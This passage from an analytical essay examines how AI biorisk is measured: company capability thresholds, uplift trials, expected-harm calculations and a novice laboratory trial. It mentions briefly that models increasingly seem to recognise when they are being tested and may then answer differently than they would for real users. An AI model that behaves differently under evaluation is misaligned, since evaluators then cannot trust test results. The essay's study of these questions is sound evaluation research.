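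An extrapolation also needs a starting point, a rate of change and an end point. For the rate, Amodei gave general trends in computing. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these trends give roughly 6- to 20-fold growth a year. But they do not show how many more steps in biology a model completes when its computing power grows tenfold. Anthropic had found signs that larger models were more capable in this area, but it did not publish that evidence.

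Senators could not check the forecast from Amodei's testimony, which he said gave the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail". He offered them private briefings and told them that the officials and researchers already briefed had all found the results troubling. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported a similar reaction at the hearing. Amodei also told the senators that the science of testing AI systems was at an early stage, and asked them to fund research on measurement.

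### Thresholds made of words

Two months later, Anthropic (2023) adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases a model's required safeguards on its capabilities. The policy sorts models into AI safety levels, or ASLs. Claude 2 was at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with resources such as search engines and textbooks. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level for which it had no adequate safeguards.

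This definition is precise in parts, but it gives no number for the increase that would count as substantial. Anthropic described a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It excluded other companies' language models from the baseline, so that a company could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's. It also suggested dividing people with the expertise of real attackers into groups with and without a model, then measuring "the delta of success between them", which is what "uplift" now means in this field.

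Anthropic did give a number for the policy's second threshold, which covered models that can operate and copy themselves without human help. A model would reach ASL-3 if it passed at least half of a set of tasks, where passing a task meant succeeding once in 10 attempts. Anthropic called its five example tasks placeholders and expected to change them. It could also have published a placeholder for biology, such as a gain of 10 percentage points on a specified kind of test, and revised it later.

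The lack of a numerical threshold weakened other parts of the policy. Anthropic planned a safety buffer so that its tests would give a warning while a model was still slightly below the level of concern. It wanted the buffer to cover a sixfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with improvements in training methods. But without a number for the threshold, nobody can calculate how far below it a model is. Anthropic also reported that earlier tests had put a model similar to Claude 2 "strictly below" ASL-3. Experts can reasonably judge that a weak model is well below a vague threshold, but this judgement gets harder as models improve.

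OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) has four risk levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if that risk was high or lower.

| Level | Main wording for known threats | What has no measure |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 (Anthropic) | Access would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse | The size of the increase |
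| Low (OpenAI) | "Comparable utility to existing resources" | How close counts as comparable |
| Medium (OpenAI) | "Meaningfully improved assistance" for existing experts | How much improvement, and in what |
| High (OpenAI) | The same improvement for anyone with basic training | As above, and how many such people must succeed |
| Critical (OpenAI) | The same improvement for anyone at all | As above |

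Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's levels specify whose ability matters. OpenAI rates helping an expert as medium risk and helping someone who has taken an introductory course as high risk. This fits the argument that far more people have basic training than expertise. But the level that blocks a release still depends on what "meaningfully" means. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative, and its sample scorecard gave "X%" in place of actual numbers for biology.

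The sample scorecard described a test in which biologists with doctorates and undergraduates wrote instructions with and without GPT, and graders judged accuracy, completeness and innovation. Six weeks later OpenAI published its trial, which used similar cohorts and the same measures. The experts' gain of 0.88 points could have put GPT-4 at low or medium risk, depending on whether a reader accepted the statistical correction and thought the gain meaningful. Either level allowed release. The students' gain of 0.25 points was more relevant to the question that could have blocked release, but the framework gave no way to decide whether that gain was too large.

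The trial's cut-off of 8 out of 10 for accuracy defined when one person had come worryingly close to success, but not how many more such people would make a model dangerous. No evidence linked a score of 8 to practical ability, so a cut-off of 7 or 9 would have been about as easy to defend. OpenAI acknowledged that it had found it difficult to turn its results into a calibrated risk threshold.

A company that applies a vague threshold to its own product can decide what it means after seeing the results. A provisional number, published with the reasons for it, would at least have made any later change to the threshold visible. Vague thresholds do have a reasonable defence, because nobody in 2023 knew what gain on a written test would make an attack much more likely. A precise number might have been wrong, and a company whose model scored just below it could have claimed the model was safe.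 Anthropic acknowledged that experts disagreed about "what increase in risk is meaningful". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz welcomed the framework and found it better than expected, but called it very vague in several places and its critical thresholds too high.

### From a test score to expected harm

A threshold needs some argument that connects a score with harm. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, set out a method for making one. Righetti works at GovAI, a non-profit research organisation, and considered only attacks by individuals or groups of up to five people that start an epidemic. The method multiplies six quantities:

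expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money. L is the share of them who could do the laboratory work, and O is the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles such as the police. R is the share who would try in a given year, E is the chance that a released pathogen causes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. AI could change several of these, but an uplift trial mainly provides evidence about L and O.

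A simpler version with invented numbers shows how this leads to a threshold. Suppose 20 people a year attempt an attack, 10 percent of them can write a workable plan using the internet, and 1 percent of those with a plan carry it out. A successful attack kills 50,000 people on average. The expected number of deaths is

20 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 50,000 = 1,000 per year

The baseline of 1,000 expected deaths a year is an average over many years, most of which would have no successful attack. If a model raised the share who can plan to 30 percent and changed nothing else, expected deaths would rise to 3,000 a year, so the model would add 2,000 a year.

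The same calculation also works backwards. If a government would accept no more than 500 additional expected deaths a year, the largest acceptable uplift in planning is

500 / (20 × 0.01 × 50,000) = 0.05

or 5 percentage points. That is a danger threshold, and an evaluator could write it down before running a test. Using the power calculation from the previous section, a trial would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 percent. None of the 2023 trials came close to that size.

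The threshold also depends on quantities that no trial measures, such as how many people attempt an attack each year. It would fall to half a percentage point if 200 people a year made an attempt instead of 20, and rise to 50 points if only 2 did. Two evaluators could agree on every test score and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous if one believes that many more people want to carry out an attack.

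Righetti applied the full method to a future AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it would raise the share of science and engineering graduates who complete the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. It would also help such graduates write plans that expert judges score at 7 out of 9 on average, on a scale like the one in RAND's trial, where the best plan scored 5.24. Righetti estimated that, without further safeguards, such a system would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from this kind of attack from 0.15 to 1.0 percent and add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti valued those deaths at about 100 billion dollars, or a little over 8 million dollars each.

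Six subject-matter experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their median for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 to 0.6 percent, which is fairly close to Righetti's. Because the reviewers were responding to Righetti's report and used the same six quantities, this agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent estimates would be. The ranges are also very wide. Righetti's 90 percent range for the yearly chance with AI runs from 0.15 to 13 percent, a nearly ninetyfold difference.

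Righetti assumed that the share of people without doctorates who would attempt an attack would double, in addition to the change in what they could do. Using the report's central values, this doubling accounts for about half of the increase in risk. More people may plausibly attempt an attack if it becomes easier, but an uplift trial provides no evidence about this, and Righetti rated the evidence on how many people would try as low.

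Righetti's method states its guesses about attempts and deaths, so two people who disagree can see which guess they disagree about. An evaluator who calls an increase "substantial" relies on the same guesses without stating them. Critics could fairly say that the calculation makes guesses look precise. The method is better suited to locating disagreements and choosing provisional thresholds than to predicting how many people will die.

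### A ratio and a cut-off for Claude Opus 4

By 2025 Anthropic was running small trials and comparing the results with a stated number. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) reported that the company's latest model gave novices "some amount of uplift" on written plans, but even the best plan from someone with access to the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic judged that its models were still below the threshold for stronger safeguards, but getting closer.

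Two months later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises the trial the company ran for that model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write an attack plan. One group had only the internet, and others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Two outside companies supplied the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed scoring guide. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, listed no comparable trial for the six other companies it examined, although OpenAI, one of the six, had run such trials earlier.

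The design fixed two of the problems described in earlier sections, though the study was still very small. It had an internet-only group, which the MIT studies lacked, and it removed the refusals that had led RAND's teams to go back to Google.

According to *Claude 4*, an unofficial guide to the models, the internet-only group scored 25 percent on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic treated any ratio up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk. The ratio for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70.

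A numerical cut-off is clearly better than "substantially" because outsiders can see how close a model came. But the ratio is unreliable when the comparison group is small. With an internet-only score of 25 percent, the cut-off of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70 percent with the model. The actual score with the model was 63 percent, which would have given a ratio of 3.15, above the cut-off, if the internet-only group had happened to score 20 percent, and 2.1 if it had scored 30 percent.

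*Claude 4* gives a spread of 13 percentage points for each average. If this is the standard deviation between participants and each group had nine people, a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.8. If the 13 points instead describe the uncertainty in the averages, the interval is wider. So the trial is good evidence that people with Opus 4 wrote higher-scoring plans, but it could not show whether the true ratio was above or below 2.8.

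The ratio also has a ceiling, because nobody can score more than 100 percent. If the internet-only score is 25 percent, the ratio cannot exceed 4. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that a fivefold gain would have required a score of 125 percent, and quotes a reply, apparently from someone at Anthropic, conceding that the measure is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". If people using only the internet scored 50 percent on an easy task, even a perfect model could not raise the ratio to 2.8.

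Neither the ratio nor the average scores in the 2023 trials show the change in the chance of success that Righetti's formula requires. Anthropic collected some evidence on this by counting critical failures, the mistakes that would stop a plan from working. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Opus 4 had substantially fewer of them. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes a more mixed finding from Anthropic's expert red teaming. Testers saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but both new models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

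### Safeguards without a finding of danger

Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 even though the measured ratio was below the cut-off. By then, according to Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, the company intended ASL-3 for models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and use such weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 had reached this level. It called its decision "precautionary and provisional" and explained that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

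Anthropic reversed the burden of proof by asking whether the evidence excluded a dangerous increase in risk. Readers of the RAND and OpenAI trials had mostly asked whether the evidence showed an increase, and took a statistically insignificant result as reassurance. By Anthropic's standard, neither trial could have cleared the models it tested, because both confidence intervals included gains that a cautious evaluator might consider too large.

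The rule suits a small trial well because uncertainty leads to more caution, so a company can't use a noisy test as an excuse not to restrict a model. However, a company following the rule will sometimes restrict harmless models. Anthropic limited the effect of such mistakes by blocking only a narrow range of biological content.

Because uncertainty about a model can trigger the rule, the decision to add safeguards is poor evidence of uplift. A company would add them to a dangerous model and to a harmless one that it had tested badly. Anthropic had other reasons for caution, including its models' rising scores on tests of biological knowledge, and it described written trials as "imperfect proxies" for real situations. *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic's report on the safeguards, describes the question of which measures to apply as "far from solved".

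### The thresholds of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its scaling policy that puts less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the revision that took effect in April, provides for regular risk reports and external review of them.

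Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with existing weapons, and CB-2 help with new ones. According to *RSP Evaluations*, Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1, because it could give specific information that would save even experts time. It also scored too high on many of the tests for them to measure further improvement. Anthropic still concluded that the risk of catastrophe was low, but this depended on judgement because the tests no longer provided much guidance.

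In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and kept the same ASL-3 protections as for an earlier model. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical and biological risk than another of its models, Claude Mythos 5.

Separating known from new weapons, as OpenAI's framework had done in 2023, makes the thresholds clearer about what kind of help matters. It also changes what a valid test would have to show. A novice's better plan is evidence about CB-1 but almost none about CB-2, where the worry is that a model extends what the most capable people can do. Evidence for CB-2 has to come from experts, who are harder to recruit in large numbers, and there may be no established correct answer to grade them against. A scoring guide works for a known procedure because specialists already know the steps. For something new, graders have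 to predict whether an idea would work, as RAND's judges did, and they can't check their predictions without doing the dangerous work.

The new approach relies on an overall judgement, which is harder for outsiders to check than the ratio of 2.53 and the cut-off of 2.8. Anyone could see that the ratio was below the cut-off and argue about whether the gap meant anything. An overall judgement can take in much more evidence, including evidence that no single score captures, but readers need to know how Anthropic weighed it. External reviewers could do some of the checking if Anthropic lets them see material that the public cannot.

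### How the 2023 forecast fared

Amodei's forecast looks good on dates alone. Its two to three years ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, slightly before that period, and by the end of it was treating its models as able to help with known weapons.

Part of Amodei's forecast has support that does not depend on anyone's choice of threshold. He expected models to become much better at science, and they did. Within a year, Claude went from scoring below leading virologists to scoring comfortably above them on written questions about laboratory problems. People with Opus 4 also wrote much better plans than people without it. Someone who had dismissed the forecast in 2023 because models were unreliable would have been wrong about how long the unreliability would last.

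The record is less clear on the more specific claim that models might fill in "all the missing pieces". Testers still found critical errors in Opus 4's work. Treating a later model as having CB-1 capabilities is a decision about which safeguards to apply, and saving an expert time is a much lower bar than supplying everything a non-expert lacks. Amodei had also forecast only a "substantial risk" without safeguards, and companies then added safeguards. The lack of an attack therefore does not refute the forecast, but it is also hard to say what result would have refuted it.

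Anthropic also made the forecast, set the thresholds, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results. Nothing suggests it acted in bad faith, and its March 2025 finding that models were still below the threshold did not fit a simple account of rising danger. But a company that expects a risk by a certain date may reasonably become more cautious as the date approaches, and its precautions will then seem to confirm the forecast. The trial scores are better evidence than the precautions, and a comparison of people doing physical laboratory work with and without a model would be stronger still.

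## Written answers in place of laboratory work

Every 2023 evaluation scored written answers. These scores can stand in for laboratory work only if people who write good answers can usually do what they describe. Nobody had checked this in 2023. The best evidence since then comes from a 2025 trial in which the research organisation Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks.

### From a correct answer to a working experiment

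A novice with error-free instructions for a harmless procedure can still fail, most obviously for lack of manual skill. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, describes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory work requires. A novice can read an instruction to add a tiny volume of liquid, but adding the same volume every time takes practice. Active Site's novices started with an exercise of this kind. Those who passed it using only the internet typically needed eight attempts, and those who also had a language model typically needed five.

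Instructions also describe what happens when everything goes well, but when an experiment fails, someone has to work out which step went wrong. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) points out that the small decisions and fixes people make at the bench never reach the methods section of a paper. A written test can include standard problems with known answers, but it can't test whether someone would find a mistake they had just made without noticing.

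Laboratory work also depends on equipment, time and other people. Instructions are written for a laboratory equipped like the writer's. OpenAI's participants had up to five hours, whereas a biological procedure can take weeks, and an early mistake may not show until much later. RAND's teams had to coordinate, but only to write a document.

Much of what written tests leave out is what researchers call tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained by practice that is hard to put into written instructions. The main disagreement behind the use of these tests is over how much the need for such skill protects against attacks.

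### The argument from past weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, formed a view on this through an oral history of the US and Soviet programmes. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that analysts wrongly apply their thinking about nuclear weapons to biological ones. Access to material and technology is a real obstacle to making nuclear weapons, but the technology for biological weapons has many civilian uses and is sold commercially, so analysts conclude that these weapons must be easy to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says they have overlooked the actual barrier, which is expertise. If so, 1a3orn was right to demand evidence that missing information is what stops people.

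*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes a Soviet institute in Russia that designed two weapons and sent them to other facilities for production, with extensive written protocols and samples. The staff there could not produce either weapon until the original designers came to help. At one plant, in Kazakhstan, production took five years. Visiting scientists filled the gaps in knowledge by working beside their colleagues. Adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment, skills and local conditions took three more years of testing, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

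Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues more broadly that expertise is spread across individuals, teams and organisations. Individuals may not know that one of their habits is essential to an experiment, a team's expertise tends to disappear when the team breaks up, and some expertise is part of how an organisation arranges its work. A language model learns from what people have written, so on this argument it can't pass on what nobody put into words. Beginners also can't tell when its advice is wrong. Turning an agent into a weapon takes further stages that each need different skills, and secret programmes are often organised in ways that make learning harder.

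Kathleen Vogel, whose studies of weapons programmes also stress tacit knowledge, sat on the advisory board of Active Site's trial.

The Soviet cases are strong evidence that documents alone can be inadequate even for trained staff with a factory and samples. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, partly because the plants had to produce weapons on an industrial scale, and a small group might attempt something much more modest. Documents also can't answer questions. The plant finally got help from visiting scientists who could, and a model falls somewhere between a document and a visiting scientist. To judge how close it comes to the scientist, we would need to know how much the visitors explained and how much they had to demonstrate, and the cases don't separate the two.

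### Brent and McKelvey's reply

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, the first version of the RAND paper mentioned earlier, that safety assessments underestimate the danger because they wrongly assume that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge. They also criticise existing benchmarks for overlooking how models could help both beginners and skilled people.

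Their main historical example is a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011 without formal training in chemistry. They also review past efforts to fully document laboratory work on viruses, as evidence that text can convey such work. They derive "elements of success" from these cases, meaning the parts of a technical project that a model can describe in words. They then question three models from 2024 about one difficult laboratory procedure and conclude that all three could guide a user through it accurately.

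The Norwegian case shows that an untrained person can sometimes learn complex technical work alone. It doesn't show how often, because Brent and McKelvey chose a person who succeeded, and most people who try and fail leave no record. The Soviet examples have the opposite bias, since Ben Ouagrham-Gormley chose them to illustrate difficulty. Explosives are also a doubtful guide to biology, because chemicals don't have to be kept alive. A large part of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is that living material is sensitive to handling.

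The conversations with the models are evidence about an earlier step in the process. Like the hackathon team, Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could recognise a good answer. They showed that models could describe the elements of success. Such a description is evidence about tacit knowledge only when someone without the skill follows it and gets a working result.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, make a more limited version of the argument that is harder to dismiss. Drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, they accept that biological work takes know-how, but argue that the simplest kind of misuse requires only foundational skills, so governments shouldn't count on inexperience to protect them. They and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley could both be right, since a state arsenal may require rare expertise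 while a small attack requires much less.

If foundational skills are enough, researchers can test part of the historical argument by checking whether beginners can learn those skills in a few weeks and whether a model helps. Anthropic has suggested that sufficiently advanced models could become a source of "otherwise tacit and inaccessible knowledge". Researchers can test that claim too, but not with a written exam.

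### What a knowledge test can rule out

A written exam can still provide useful evidence, mostly when people or models fail it. If an attack requires certain knowledge, nobody can succeed without it, so

P(success) = P(has the knowledge) × P(success, given the knowledge)

The last term can't exceed 1, so the chance of success can't exceed the chance of having the knowledge. Poor results on a written test can therefore help rule out danger. If only 5 percent of people can answer the necessary questions with a model's help, at most 5 percent could carry out the attack. Good results can't establish danger, because the test doesn't measure the last term. If 90 percent can answer, the share who could succeed might be anything from 0 to 90 percent.

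A model's low score on a written test is reassuring only if the tested knowledge is necessary for every route an attacker might take, not only the one the examiner had in mind, and the attacker cannot get it elsewhere. These conditions can easily fail. For example, an attacker who looks up a fact the model lacks in a textbook may still benefit from the model's help with everything else.

A failed answer must also mean that the model lacks the knowledge, and refusals undermine this. Imagine a model that knows the answers to 80 percent of the questions but refuses half of them, regardless of whether it knows the answer. Its score is

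0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

A low score from a model that refuses questions is evidence about its safeguards, which anyone with the model's weights could remove. For example, a model that would score 80 percent without safeguards could refuse enough questions to fall below a pass mark of 50 percent, and the evaluator would report a failure. RAND's teams had this problem with model A.

A low score may also reflect weak prompting, because a model may answer a vague question poorly and a precise one well. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), SecureBio and RAND's reanalysis of Active Site's trial, found that mid-2025 models handled low-quality prompts much less well than 2026 models. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that models increasingly seem to recognise when someone is testing them. Their answers in a test may then differ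 from what they would tell a real user.

Evaluators can correct much of this by testing a version of the model without safeguards and having skilled people write the prompts. In its 2023 tests of GPT-4, OpenAI gave its experts a version without safeguards. But the best available prompts are suitable only for ruling out danger. To learn what beginners would get from a model, researchers need the clumsy questions that beginners actually ask. Readers of the 2023 evaluations often used a single score for both purposes, although one score can't serve both.

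*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduces a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, gives three reasons to test knowledge even if the real bottleneck lies elsewhere. Automation and outsourcing may shrink the other obstacles, some knowledge helps people get past those obstacles, and knowing about more dangerous threats could make an attack worse. These are good reasons to care what a model knows, but they don't make a high score evidence that its users could carry out an attack, because each concerns how much the knowledge would matter if someone could use it.

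A written test can also reassure only when a model fails it, so it is of little use once every important model passes. According to Transformer, leading models have for years scored nearly perfectly on two of the most common tests, one about laboratory protocols and the other about hazardous knowledge.

### Troubleshooting questions and the Virology Capabilities Test

In spring 2025, SecureBio tried to get closer to practice with the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions concern problems that arise during laboratory work. SecureBio designed them to be hard for expert virologists with internet access. Transformer reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of the experts. This ranking doesn't show how often o3 was right, because a model can outscore nearly all the experts on such a hard test and still give many wrong answers.

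The result surprised Jasper Götting, one of the researchers behind the test, because the questions had seemed to depend on experience. Götting suggests that people may call some knowledge tacit only because no human can hold so many scattered facts in mind without years of practice to connect them, while a model can. If this is right, part of what laboratories teach by apprenticeship was already in print, spread across thousands of papers and forum posts.

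That partly supports Brent and McKelvey. However, a written test can contain only the practical knowledge that its writers could put into words. The skills that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers hardest to transfer, including habits that people don't know they have, could never appear as questions. Even a perfect score would not show how much of that skill an experiment needs.

Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test also gives the model an expert's description of the problem and a list of possible answers. A beginner at the bench would have to write that description, which means noticing that something looks wrong and deciding which details matter, and then judge the model's reply and carry out the remedy. The test measures what a model can do with a good description of the problem, which is still the model output link in the chain.

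*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports giving biology novices several sets of questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy worked on written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did longer computer tasks, usually one each. Novices with models did better than novices with only the internet. This is much better evidence of uplift than a model's own score, but the tasks were "in silico", meaning done on a computer, and nobody in the study had to make an experiment work.

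Making the questions more realistic lowers the scores. *LABBench2* (2026), a revision of an earlier biology benchmark, replaces multiple choice with free-response questions, some of which require models to search for material or work with files. Accuracy was 26 to 46 percent lower than on the earlier version, depending on the model. The developers attribute the drop to the more realistic format, though some of it could come from the new questions being harder in other ways.

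In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data. OpenAI noted that existing benchmarks rely on images selected for scientific papers and may miss failed experiments and ambiguous results. The new tasks address this weakness, but their data still come from experiments that someone else was able to run.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

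*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* distinguishes "real uplift", a gain in what an unskilled person can do at the bench, from a gain in knowledge. The study was a small pilot with untrained people. Other laboratory studies before 2026 also had ten or fewer participants, or were brief. If all ten people in a pilot fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, by the calculation used earlier for the hackathon.

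Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at Active Site reported the larger test in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

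The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together modelled a longer laboratory process. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers assigned the groups.

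Hong and colleagues avoided several of the faults described in earlier sections. They registered their main outcome in advance and kept the assessors from knowing who had used a model. They blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, for the internet-only group. Four people in that group admitted to occasional use anyway, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

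The main outcome was completing all three core tasks (tasks 2 to 4). Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759).

The table gives the results by task. Hong and colleagues published the rates for task 2 and for the core sequence, and the other rates follow from the differences and ratios they published.

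| Task | With models | Internet only | Ratio | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: preliminary exercise in measuring | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.329 |
| 2: mostly careful handling and judging by eye | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.059 |
| 3: planning on a computer, then bench work | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.752 |
| 4: open only to people who had passed task 2 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.192 |
| 5: analysing a sample | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.290 |
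| Tasks 2, 3 and 4 all completed | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.759 |

People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference on Task 2 came closest to significance, and people with models also passed that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7 percent of those with models passed Task 2, compared with 62.5 percent of those without (p = 0.025).

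The argument over OpenAI's statistics also applies here. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks because they regarded each task as a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for five tasks would lower the significance cutoff to 0.01, which the result for regular attenders would not meet. The task 2 result suggests a modest benefit but does not establish one.

Because so few people finished, the researchers also combined the evidence from all five tasks after seeing the results. They used a Bayesian model, which estimates how plausible different effect sizes are given the data and some starting assumptions, and allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that access to AI models multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 (95 percent credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 percent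 probability of any benefit. For the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

The combined estimate uses the data better than the count of finishers, but it assumes the tasks are examples of one broader type, so that results on the easier tasks inform estimates for the harder ones. Task 2 supplied many of the successes. If models help with careful handling but not with planning, an average over both does not describe either very well.

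### How much the null result shows

Only nine of 153 people completed the core tasks, which is the floor effect described in the section on RAND's trial. The trial is therefore much more informative about some questions than others.

The trial is quite informative about the difference in percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. Hong and colleagues had planned for a gain of 21.6 points, and the experts and skilled forecasters they surveyed had predicted a gain of 15 points, from 12 percent completion without models to 27 percent with them. Both gains lie far outside the interval. Measured in percentage points, the result therefore supports the conclusion of Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that it gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

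The same result is imprecise when expressed as a ratio. The interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The data are compatible, for example, with a true increase from 4 to 10 percent, which would mean two and a half times as many successes for the same number of attempts. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

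Progress through the tasks is more informative than completion alone. Hong and colleagues divided tasks 2 to 5 into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. That count overstates the strength of the evidence because the steps, like the five tasks in OpenAI's trial, are not independent. Anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones. An analysis that accounted for each person's furthest step put the probability of a benefit between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. Models probably helped beginners get started and get further, even if they didn't help them finish within eight weeks.

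Several features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to find a supplier or join the tasks into one continuous process. Other features made success harder. Participants could work only in four-hour sessions, could not study at home or ask another person for help, and had eight weeks, while a determined group could take much longer. The 5 percent completion rate is therefore a poor estimate of what such a group could do, with or without a model.

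The trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason for caution about the 2023 proxies, because it shows that strong models can provide a great deal of relevant text without producing a large increase in finished laboratory work. It doesn't show how many points on OpenAI's scale, or RAND's, correspond to a given gain in the laboratory. To learn that, researchers would have to give the same people a written test and a laboratory task. Hong and colleagues also recorded prior biology experience, which did not predict success on task 2, although scores on a test of reasoning with shapes and patterns did. Everyone in the trial was close to a beginner, so this result is little evidence about real expertise, but it suggests that a small amount of biology experience is a weak predictor of success in the laboratory.

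### Bad advice and unskilled hands

The trial's results by task don't fit the tacit knowledge argument well, even though the trial as a whole could be read as supporting it. Task 2 relied on sterile technique and on judging by eye, skills that people usually learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet-only group passed it, far more than the researchers expected. This supports Jia and colleagues' view that foundational skills are too easy to acquire to serve as protection. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, so video may convey some of the skills that text leaves out.

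Task 3 was much harder, and part of it took place on a computer. Participants had to select materials and a method before starting the bench work. In the original analysis, 60 people with models requested materials and 56 of them chose the right ones, but only 12 succeeded. This suggests that they had the right plan but lacked the skill to carry it out.

Rodriguez and colleagues went back to the laboratory notebooks and found a different explanation. Many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 33 people used the right materials, and only 29 of those also used a method that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, which is 41 percent, whereas 12 of the 56 people who had seemed to be on the right path is 21 percent. The models' advice had often been wrong at a stage that required no manual skill.

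The 41 percent probably overestimates how well everyone would have done with the right advice. People who found a workable approach despite the models' mistakes were likely more careful or more able than the rest, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that others might have failed at the bench anyway. The figure also covers only people with models, so it can't measure uplift. But it does show that the trial mixed two obstacles, finding a workable approach and carrying it out at the bench, and that better models could remove the first without any improvement in bench skill.

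The way participants used the models was another limitation. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded an image, although much of the work involved judging what something looked like. People who used models more did not do noticeably better on task 2. By the end, the group with models found them less helpful than it had in the second week, while the internet-only group had become more convinced that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know what to ask or how to recognise an incomplete answer, the same difficulty that the hackathon participants had in 2023.

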